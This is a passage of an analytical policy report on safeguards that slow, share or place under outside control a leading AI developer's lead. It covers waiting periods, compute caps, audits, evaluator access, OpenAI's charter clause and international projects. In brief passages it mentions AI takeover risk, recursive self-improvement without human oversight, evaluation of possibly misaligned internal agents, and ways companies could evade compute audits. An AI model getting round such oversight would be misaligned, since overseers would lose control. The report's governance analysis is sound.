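Developers that hide their internal models have a harder time earning trust. In their later game, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a firm's internal progress becomes visible. A longer delay lets a firm get further ahead in secret while appearing to keep to a safe pace. At moderate levels of risk, a long enough delay makes joint restraint impossible. Secrecy can therefore protect a developer's lead while making it much less useful for safety, and a leader that wants credit for slowing down has to let others see its internal models, or at least their dates and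 test scores.

A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea that a lead encourages caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely and move one and a half steps. The unsafe option brought a higher immediate reward but a growing chance of a personal setback. Players who were ahead tended to choose it less often, and players who fell behind chose it more often.

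If companies behave like this, a lead makes the leader more careful and its pursuers more reckless, and the net effect depends on how dangerous the pursuers' models are. But the evidence is weak. The experiment supported neither of its preregistered hypotheses, and the effect of being ahead was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other. A real catastrophe would also harm careful developers, but the players in the experiment risked only their own winnings, as do the unsafe developers in *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of an AI race.

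Anthropic's record on promises does not help others trust it. One critic, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that employees had called the old policy an explicit commitment and said outsiders should hold the company to it. Williams and Freund mostly accept Anthropic's reasons for the change, but agree that the company failed to correct the impression that its promise to pause was binding. If people who follow the company closely could misjudge how firm the old promise was, a foreign government has little reason to rely on the new one.

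Developers have sometimes slowed down. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, and Anthropic announced in November that it was delaying its next large training run by at least six weeks. But neither case shows a developer spending a lead, because nobody outside these companies knows how far ahead they were. A six-week delay would use up most of a two-month lead but only a small part of a one-year lead. A developer could provide better evidence by letting an outside evaluator measure its lead before and after a delay, and by continuing to hold back as the gap closed.

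## Safeguards that slow the leader

A brake on AI development slows even a developer whose models are perfectly secure and aligned. During 2026, such brakes went from a fringe idea to a measure that Anthropic applied to itself and asked legislators to impose on all frontier developers.

### Four kinds of brake

A company can delay training its next model. It can finish the model but wait before using it for research. It can require people to approve research decisions, such as which experiments to run. Or it can cap the computing power that goes into making models more capable.

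Human approval reduces the pace of research proportionally more as AI gets faster. Suppose a round of research takes people ten days and AI systems two, a fivefold speedup. If people then need three days to review each round before the next begins, a round takes five days and the speedup falls to twofold. If the AI systems later cut their part to half a day, research would run at about 2.9 times the old pace, instead of 20 times without review. The pace could never exceed about 3.3 times the old one, because the review alone takes three days.

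This safeguard works only if the reviewers take the full three days. A company in a hurry could let them approve experiments in batches, or assign the reviews to another AI system.

Anthropic's leaders want people to keep some role in AI development. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, without human oversight. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let a chain of models build one another without human understanding. Requiring human approval for major research decisions would be the most direct way to prevent this.

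### What developers did and proposed in 2026

In June, Anthropic's in-house research institute promised to help build the systems that "a credible slowdown or pause would require" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In late July, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their reason, quoted by Reece (2026), was that society may need "the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown but were not yet asking for one.

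By November 30, Anthropic had gone further and delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It has used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

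Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research into making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers may use the model immediately. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that the company calls these steps experiments and has not made them permanent.

Amodei proposed that legislation require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. He compared the wait to a control rod that keeps the automation of AI research from "accelerating out of control". The law would also block companies from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

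None of these reasons is that a developer's lead is dangerous. Willison reports that the employees who signed the July letter were concerned about intense competitive pressure. Such pressure is worst when leads are small. Amodei mentions the gaps between companies only to show how large a sacrifice the six-week delay was. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He comes closest to treating a lead as a danger when he admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", but there he is worried about the pace of the whole field.

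The threshold rule, like OpenAI's duty to halt, would hardly restrain a developer whose safeguards work. A waiting period would restrain that developer more, because good safeguards do not shorten it.

### What a wait costs

If a new model would raise a company's pace of research from $v_0$ to $v_1$, and the company waits $w$ months before using it, the company loses

$$C = (v_1 - v_0) \times w$$

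baseline months of progress. Suppose research runs at double pace and would run at 2.5 times the old pace with the new model. Half a month's wait then costs a quarter of a baseline month, which the company could make up in three days at the faster pace. A wait of two to three months costs between 1 and 1.5 baseline months. For a developer that is 15 baseline months ahead, the short wait removes less than 2% of the lead and the longest about 10%.

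The same wait loses far more progress when a new model would greatly speed up research. If the pace would rise from 2 to 6, waiting half a month loses two baseline months of progress. The comparison with a control rod is apt because the wait holds back a developer most when its research is accelerating fastest.

If a company improves its models continually but has to wait before using each one for research, it will always be doing research with a model as old as the wait. If the pace of research would otherwise double every six months, a half-month wait would lower it by about 6%, a two-month wait by 21% and a three-month wait by 29%. These figures leave out the further slowdown that occurs because slower research delays later models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggested a much harsher version, under which companies could use only models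 that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. By the same calculation, that would cut the pace by about 65%.

Forecasts that do count the effect on later models give somewhat larger delays. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These medians are highly uncertain, and the forecasters generously assume that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

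Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because research would continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped that slowing down might add a year or two.

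### Why six weeks may amount to two or three days

The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining to matter less than its 14-day wait would if Anthropic maintained it, even though the delay looks more drastic. In the project's modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low because the forecasters assume that the rest of Anthropic's research continues. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use what its researchers have learned since November, so the model should be better than the one it would have started in November. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) makes a similar argument against rules that block training, which is that better methods accumulate in the meantime and the developer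 catches up quickly once it can train again.

The formula for a wait gives a rough check. If the new model would have raised the pace of research from 2 to 2.5 times the baseline, Anthropic would have lost about 0.7 baseline months by getting it six weeks later, or eight days' work at the faster pace. That figure ignores any improvement in the delayed model, so the true loss should be smaller, and two to three days is plausible. If Anthropic had instead stopped all capabilities work for six weeks at double pace, it would have lost nearly three baseline months.

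Anthropic may be slowing itself more by moving staff than by delaying a training run. It had already transferred dozens of technical people from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) cites these moves to argue that the company has done more than delay a training run.

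### Capping research compute

Of the safeguards with published estimates, a limit on compute would slow the leader most. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), an example company spends 64% of its compute on making models more capable and 19% on serving customers. The proposal would have it move most of the research compute to customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, but they think even this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

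In Greenblatt's model of software progress, a cut from 64% to 15% would roughly halve the pace if research labour stayed the same. But if automated researchers did all the work, the cap would reduce labour too, and the pace would fall to less than a quarter of its original level. The cap therefore slows a company more as it automates more of its research.

Other models also suggest that limiting compute slows progress a great deal. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of AI time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI systems can complete. But this result depends on an assumption that rules out self-sustaining acceleration from software alone, which is the case where slowing the leader would matter most.

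### One company or all of them

The effect of a brake on a lead depends on who has to slow down and when. Suppose the leader is four months ahead of a follower on the same path and both work at double the normal pace, so the gap is 8 baseline months. The table shows the position four months after a brake begins. In every case but the last, braking means returning to the normal pace.

| Brake | Gap, in baseline months | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's level |
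|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 months |
| Only the leader slows down | 4 | 2 months |
| Each slows down on reaching the level where the leader began braking | 4 | 4 months |
| Both slow down on the same day | 8 | 8 months |
| Neither may go beyond the leader's present level | 0 | None |

A safeguard that slows only the leader shortens its lead in calendar time. If the safeguard slows every developer equally at the same level of capability, the lead stays at four months, but those months represent only half as much progress. A defence ministry worried about a rival's capabilities should prefer this shared slowdown to none.

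If regulators slow the whole industry on the same day, after one company has pulled ahead, they may lengthen that company's lead. The gap stays at eight baseline months, and the follower, now slowed to normal pace, needs eight months to cover it.

A cap set as a percentage of each company's compute preserves the leader's advantage. If two companies may each use 15% of their compute for capabilities research, the one with twice the compute still has twice as much for research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* instead proposes a fixed ceiling on total research compute, with a progressive tax below it. The ceiling would hold the largest developers to the same amount, and the tax would fall most heavily on whichever company used the most. The tax is meant for harms that society needs time to adapt to, which makes it unusually relevant to a destabilizing lead.

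Anthropic's 14-day wait might also narrow leads if other developers adopted it, because it covers only models that advance the frontier. A follower whose new model matched the leader's would not have to wait. But a company often cannot tell whether its model advances the frontier.

The last row of the table resembles a proposal that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made in November. Developers would adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The leader would have to stop at the limit while its rivals caught up, but it would pull ahead again if it met the monitoring standard first.

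In reply, Kaplan published Anthropic's own record of pretraining loss and discussed the drawbacks of limiting it. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later, so two companies at the same limit could still differ greatly in capability. Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would be worse at predicting ordinary text than its other abilities would suggest.

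### If less careful rivals catch up

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among leading AI developers that progress may have to slow, and that no company can risk slowing down alone. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Karpf reports that Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's proposal by September, though supporting a slowdown requires much less of him than joining one.

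If the worry is a destabilizing lead, a rival catching up partly solves the problem. The objection that safeguards let rivals catch up is strongest when the rival would use its new position recklessly. A law that covers every American developer addresses this objection only for rivals inside the United States.

Supporters of an American slowdown answer concerns about China in two ways. Lifland and colleagues argue that it would slow Chinese companies too, since they would have less capable American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which matters more than a few months of research. Parrack also considers how this could go wrong, for example if China pooled its compute while American companies could not, or if export controls failed.

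The compute argument may reassure Americans, but it would not reassure the Chinese government. A Chinese planner who feared American dominance would see that the United States had slowed its research but still had nine times China's compute and could speed up again whenever it chose.

There is also a limit to how long the United States could slow down alone. If Amodei is right that American models are at most 6 to 12 months ahead, the four-month delay from a 60-day wait would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead, assuming China did not slow down at all. A one-year delay from a compute cap would use up all of it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that America has other ways to restrain China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would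 take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. Even on the more optimistic view, the American lead would allow a wait of a few months but not a long slowdown.

### Checking that a company has slowed down

When Anthropic announced its delay, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether anyone could rule out that the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders may be unable to tell a deliberate delay from a normal pause between two large training runs.

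A waiting period is easier to define. Under annawang's proposal, a developer would send an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could then use the model only for safety testing for a set number of days. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, with an exception for emergencies. The hash would prove which model the developer had registered and when, but could not show whether researchers had used it for other work before the wait ended.

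To verify that a leading developer had slowed down, auditors would need to know what its computers were doing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that a company could evade nearly any restriction short of switching off the chips by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors. Lifland proposes that companies log every job, classify it by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to check.

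Dean and Larsen (2026), in the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, accept that a company determined to cheat could get around basic logging. They list seven kinds of attack, including using outside compute and labelling capabilities research as something else, and argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. That would still be far below the 64% in their example, so an imperfect audit could enforce a large cut much better than a small one. Anthropic's 14-day wait is similarly hard to verify because it affects so little research.

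### Protecting the companies already in front

Karpf objects that Amodei is proposing rules for a race his own company is winning. Amodei would apply them only to companies at or near the frontier, so a newcomer far behind would face no wait and no cap. But the rules would start to apply just as the newcomer became a serious competitor, and if they slowed both companies equally, the newcomer would take longer to catch up.

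Compute caps could also strengthen the leader's finances. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. A company with plenty of demand could sell that extra capacity and spend the revenue on more chips to use when the cap ends. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* avoids some of these problems because its slowdown, which lasts until 2040, comes with public AI research and dozens of companies catching up to the frontier. Without such sharing, a slowdown could leave the leading companies with most of their advantage and more time to profit from it.

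## Safeguards that share the lead or place it under outside control

A slower leader still has sole use of its best models and decides alone what to do with them. Several proposals address this by letting outsiders use the models, inspect the research, receive some of the profits or take part in the decisions.

### Releasing models sooner

A developer can reduce the internal-external gap more easily than any other part of its lead, because it only has to let other people use what it has already built. If the imaginary developer kept each model to itself for one month instead of six, its gap would shrink from 12 baseline months to 2.

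A limit set in baseline months would become stricter as research sped up. If a developer could never be more than three baseline months ahead of its public models, it would have six weeks to test and release each new model if research ran twice as fast, but only nine days if it ran ten times as fast. Nine days is very little time for safety testing, so the developer would have to leave the model unused until it finished testing.

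Releasing the best models early would help with all three harms that a lead can cause. Officials could see what the models do, potential victims of a coup would have tools nearly as good as the plotters', and rivals could learn from the models' answers, which would shrink the lead. But criminals could also use the models.

Anthropic faced this conflict in November 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei wrote that the pause would last until Anthropic's filters against misuse improved. Anthropic can still use new models itself after its voluntary 14-day wait. If the pause lasted three months while research ran at double pace, the company's internal models could move further ahead of its public ones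 by as much as six months of progress at the baseline pace.

Anthropic can monitor its staff much more closely than its millions of customers, which is a good reason to treat the two groups differently. A misuse safeguard can therefore be justified and still widen the gap between them.

A developer could reduce this conflict by promising not to use a new model for capabilities research until outsiders can use it too. Safety research could continue in the meantime. The promise would give the developer a strong reason to improve its filters quickly, but also a reason to declare them ready too soon, so someone outside the company would have to approve the release.

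### The withdrawal of June 2026

Governments can also widen the gap. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes how Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June to comply with a Trump administration directive against their use by foreign nationals. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing national security concerns. The models became available again the next day.

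It is less clear how much Anthropic itself kept using the two models during those weeks. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so some of the company's foreign researchers may have lost access. The rule concerned foreign nationals, so it did not require American staff to stop using the models.

The order did not prevent Anthropic from having a stronger model soon afterwards. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses Model 2, an unreleased system that appears in the company's account of its position on July 15. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Newer models therefore do not always do better on this test. Mowshowitz suggests several good reasons for keeping Model 2 internal.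 It might be specialised for Anthropic's own work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up other developers.

A foreign government would have seen the June order as evidence that Washington regarded access to the best models as a national advantage. A law requiring early release would do little to reassure that government if the same officials could suspend foreigners' access whenever they chose.

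### Access for selected outsiders

Releasing a model only to vetted organisations is a compromise between secrecy and general release. The developer might start with public testing bodies, companies that maintain important software, and researchers who study the effects of AI. These groups could prepare defences while the developer improved its filters for everyone else.

The risk grows with the number of organisations given access. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of misusing or leaking its access in a year, the chance of at least one failure that year would be about 10% with 20 organisations and 63% with 200. A short list is safer, but it gives the few organisations the developer chooses an advantage over everyone else. A public body could choose them instead, and could include the developer's critics and competitors.

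Clymer and colleagues write that spreading AI capabilities may strengthen defences against misuse, distribute AI's benefits more widely and reduce the concentration of power. They still recommend caution once models can improve quickly enough to cause extreme catastrophes, until society has shown it can withstand attacks on that scale. On that view, the case for sharing a model weakens just as the lead becomes most dangerous. Giving access only to selected defenders seems easier to justify than sharing the model with everyone or with no one, although it would do little for a rival state left off the list.

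### What METR could see and what it could publish

A developer can also tell outsiders about its models without letting them use any. METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the best test so far of how well this works. According to Mowshowitz, the internal data Anthropic shared included forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented.

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's own findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence, but METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

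METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who cannot see it therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. If the evidence had been a simple measurement, such as the date a model finished training, an evaluator's report of it would have been nearly as useful as the data.

Redactions had mattered much less a few months earlier, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions, apart from those noted in the report.

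The difference probably has a lot to do with the subject. The earlier exercise examined whether AI agents inside the companies might be misaligned. Learning that a company's model is deceptive doesn't help a rival build a better one, whereas evidence about how the company speeds up its research could be very useful. If the subject does explain the difference, outside evaluation will work better for misalignment than for leads, because the information that reveals a lead often helps sustain it. But METR also had deeper access to Anthropic's research data in the later assessment, which would have given the company more to redact on any subject.

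### Parliament asks for the evidence

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. The company refused a week later. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and said the company was still assessing this trade-off.

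Byrne replied the same day, under the same title (2026), and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish the material did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the better argument on confidentiality. Legislators do not train AI models, so showing a committee the report would accelerate other developers only if it leaked. That risk is real, and it would grow if every country where Anthropic does business made the same request. But Anthropic could let members read the report in a secure room without giving them a copy, or METR could answer their questions in private.

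Someone who worries mainly about a destabilizing lead might even want competitors to see the evidence, since that would help them catch up. But the whole field might then move faster, leaving legislators less time. Regulators can avoid this choice by asking how far ahead a developer is, but not how it got there. The access dates and test scores needed to estimate a lead would be of limited use to an engineer trying to close it.

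A voluntary arrangement lets the company draw that line. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all, and he endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A legal power to demand evidence would prevent the company from offering access on condition that it controlled what evaluators told the government. It might also lead companies to keep fewer records, unless the law specified which ones they had to keep.

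### How evaluators improve a company's account

Even evaluators who cannot publish everything can correct what a company publishes about itself. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small-sample staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

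The public version of the August report put the speed-up from AI below a doubling, but Brinsa points out that the private version added that a doubling overall "seems plausible". Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so that qualification mattered more to readers than a small difference in the estimate would suggest. The public learned of it only because an outsider had read both versions.

Slow reporting is another weakness. When Anthropic publishes a risk report, its account of the company's position can be up to a month old, which Mowshowitz considers a long time at the current pace. At double the baseline pace, a month's delay leaves the report about two baseline months out of date.

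Evaluators based inside the company could shorten that delay. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, and they had started work by the end of November. He wants the law to require every frontier developer to give such evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps. Lifland supports the requirement.

Under Amodei's proposal, these evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices and risk controls are adequate and work as described. The imaginary developer would pass these evaluations. To address its lead, the law would also have to let evaluators compare companies, report the pace of research and the internal-external gap, and warn officials without the company's permission. This would be one of the easier additions to existing proposals because it requires little more access than the evaluators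 would already have.

The effect of a warning also depends on which government receives it. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers promptly warn their home governments of catastrophic risks from new capabilities. They suggest continuous testing of internal models, interviews with technical staff and perhaps new legal powers to intervene quickly. Such disclosure would give lawmakers more time to respond and make it harder for a few executives to plot in secret. It would not reassure a foreign government, which might worry more if it learned that its rival's officials received regular briefings on the world's most powerful models.

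### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project was safety-conscious, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

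In Armstrong and colleagues' game, disaster is less likely with two teams than with five, so the race would become somewhat safer if some teams dropped out to help the leader. If every other team did so, the leader would have no reason to skimp on safety to stay ahead.

The same promise could greatly increase the leader's power. In Greenblatt's model of software progress, two equally equipped companies with automated researchers would double their pace by pooling their computing power. If each had been working at the baseline pace, the combined project would gain 12 baseline months a year on any third company that stayed outside. The promise reduces the danger of a careless race by creating the kind of destabilizing lead this report is about.

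A revised promise could avoid some of this. The follower could offer its safety researchers and help with security, but keep its computing power out of capabilities research. It could also ask for seats on a joint board before giving any help. But a leader with a comfortable advantage might refuse to give up any control for help it did not need.

The Charter's wording also leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is close enough, safe enough and similar enough in its values. Several companies, including OpenAI, might meet the two-year test at once, and the Charter doesn't say who should then assist whom. Competition law could be a further obstacle, because regulators usually object when the largest firms in an industry agree to stop competing.

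For now, the clause is better evidence of what OpenAI feared in 2018 than of what it would do today. OpenAI has not announced that any rival has met the conditions, and it has not turned the promise into a procedure in its safety framework. The framework mentions rivals only as a possible reason to relax safeguards. In 2026, Altman and Brockman argued that competition helps prevent concentrated power, which fits badly with a promise to stop competing. A company could hold both views if it wanted competition until the final stage and cooperation after that, but it would need to explain when the final stage begins.

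### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI developers would commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits. As with income tax, the rates would rise as a company's profits became a larger share of the world's economic output. A company might sign readily while such profits seemed unlikely, since the promise would cost it almost nothing unless it became more profitable than any business in history.

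Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year and a company owes half of any annual profit above 1% of that ($1.2 trillion). A company that made $3 trillion would give away $900 billion and keep $2.1 trillion. One that made $1 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned in a year, would owe nothing.

The study of the clause discussed earlier finds that sharing the money could make a race safer because rivals would have less to lose from coming second. Sharing could also reduce the resentment of people who lose their jobs to AI. But the harms of a destabilizing lead come mostly from what the leader can do with its models, and a company can still control its models after sharing the money.

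Profits may also be a late and unreliable sign of power. A developer that keeps its best models internal earns nothing from selling them, so a policy that widens the gap between its internal and released models could reduce what it owes. A government that used a company's models to gain a military advantage might pay only an ordinary contract price. In both cases, the lead could become dangerous while the company's profits were still well below the level that triggers any payment.

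Receiving $900 billion a year would give the recipients some power, since they could buy computing capacity, fund rival laboratories and strengthen public institutions. How much this limited the company would depend on who received the money. Cash payments to individuals would make many people better off, but a fund for public AI research would do more to reduce the company's lead. If the company chose the recipients, the payments might increase its influence, since charities and governments that depended on them would hesitate to criticise it.

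A developer could share power more directly by giving outsiders votes on how it uses its models, a guaranteed share of its computing power or a right to use its best systems. A promise to share only profits would let Anthropic's founders keep their special voting shares. It would also face a commitment problem, because a foreign government would need a reason to believe that the payments would continue. The developer's home courts might enforce the contract against the company, but probably not against a government that had decided to take the company over.

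### One national project

Some people would rather have the government hold the lead than a private company. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the government try to reach AGI first through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A national project could bring the best researchers and most of the country's computing power under one set of security rules. Elected officials would oversee it, and American companies would no longer have to race one another.

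In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, published in December 2024, Forethought's researchers argued tentatively against centralizing Western AGI development in one project. They expected centralization to concentrate power further, because a single project would have no domestic competitors to check it. They were less sure about its other effects. Centralization would end the race among Western companies but might intensify the race with China. A single project could have stronger security but would also be a more attractive target.

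The argument about power depends on how close the separate projects are in capability. If a small group has a 5% chance each year of taking control of any given project, then with three independent projects it has about a 14% chance of capturing at least one and about a 0.01% chance of capturing all three. When the projects have similar capabilities, the other two can probably resist a captured one, so three projects are much safer than one. If one project is 15 baseline months ahead, the others offer little protection, and the danger is closer to the 5% chance that the group captures the leader. Keeping several projects therefore helps most when something else keeps their capabilities close together.

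A national project would transfer the lead to a government, and pooling the country's computing power would probably widen that lead. Legislators would learn about new capabilities sooner if the project reported to them, but citizens would have to rely on courts and elections to control a government that needed their cooperation much less. A rival state would have even more reason for alarm than it has when a private company holds the lead.

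Amodei proposes a lighter form of public control, in which companies would keep developing AI but the government could block releases, training runs and internal use. As Lifland quotes the proposal, officials would have to follow a defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The power to block internal use matters most for limiting a developer's lead, because restrictions on outside access can leave that lead intact, as the June order shows.

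Lifland expects many problems with this power but supports it, arguing that companies should not be trusted to weigh public risks against their own benefits. Lifland also doubts that any process could avoid contested decisions while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Under Amodei's wording, officials could block a model that presents an unacceptable risk to the public. If the law counted a dangerous concentration of power as such a risk, officials could act against a developer's lead even when every other safeguard was working. They would be less likely to act if their own government was gaining the power, so courts or legislators would also need some authority over the decision.

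### A joint project between countries

An international project could reassure the countries that belong to it in a way that a national one could not. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). It would be a highly secure laboratory supported by its member states, and the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep their AI below a certain level.

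No member would have a lead over the others if all had the same access to the results. Equal access would depend on details such as who held the weights, who ran the data centres and who could approve a new use. If the laboratory were in the United States, the US government could seize it. Members could reduce this risk by splitting the keys that unlock the weights between countries, or by spreading the necessary computers across several countries, so that no member could run the best model alone.

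Voting rules involve a similar compromise. If any member could veto a use of the model, both a power grab and an urgent response to a cyberattack would need everyone's consent. If ten members each independently approved a reasonable request 95% of the time, all ten would approve it only about 60% of the time. Requiring only eight approvals would let through about 99% of such requests, but three members could then stop the other seven only if all three voted against a request.

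The consortium would also concentrate power more completely than any company has so far. If a small group captured it, no other laboratory could respond. Even if its members agreed with one another, they might still use the technology against their own citizens. Forethought's objection to a single Western project therefore applies here too, although rival governments would watch one another more closely than officials of the same government usually do.

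Whether a joint project calms rivals or provokes them depends on its members. A consortium of democracies would make its members more secure from one another, but China would face a larger opponent. A project that included both the United States and China would remove the most dangerous lead, but the two countries would have to share their most valuable technology while still distrusting each other. Each new member would also weaken the project's security by bringing staff whom its own intelligence service could recruit. This kind of project would most fully address the fear of a rival's attack, but it is also the least likely to exist before automated research has made leads much larger.

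### Limits that a rival can check

Rivals can reassure each other without sharing a laboratory. A leader could promise to limit its computing power, or what it uses its models for, and let its rival check that it complies. The promise helps only to the extent that the rival believes it.

Powell's condition for war gives a rough idea of how convincing the checks must be. Let an unrestricted leader expect to gain 0.3 of the stakes, and let a leader that keeps its promise gain nothing. If the rival puts the chance of cheating at $q$ and an attack would destroy a fraction $d$ of the stakes, the rival is tempted to attack when

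$$q > \frac{d}{0.3(1-d)}$$

If an attack would destroy a tenth of the stakes, inspections only have to persuade the rival that the chance of cheating is below about 37%. If sabotage such as hacking would destroy just 2%, the chance has to be below about 7%. Fairly weak inspections might therefore be enough to prevent a war but not hacking.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were training, and the developer would give inspectors a record of the whole run. The inspectors could repeat small parts of the training to see whether the results matched the saved snapshots. They could examine a random sample of chips instead of all of them. If 1% of the chips had been used to break the rules, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

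A random sample cannot include chips in a data centre that the inspectors do not know about, so countries would also have to track sales of advanced chips and look for buildings that use large amounts of electricity. Better algorithms are harder to detect, because a developer could double what it gets from each chip without buying more. A limit on computing power would slow the leader's research and make its progress easier to predict, but the limit would need to fall over time to keep the same effect.

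Limits on use would address a rival's fears more precisely but would be much harder to verify. A model that searches a country's own software for flaws does nearly the same work as one that prepares an attack on a neighbour. To tell the two uses apart, inspectors would have to read the requests, which might contain military secrets. They could more easily check broad categories, such as how much computing power serves customers and how much goes to research.

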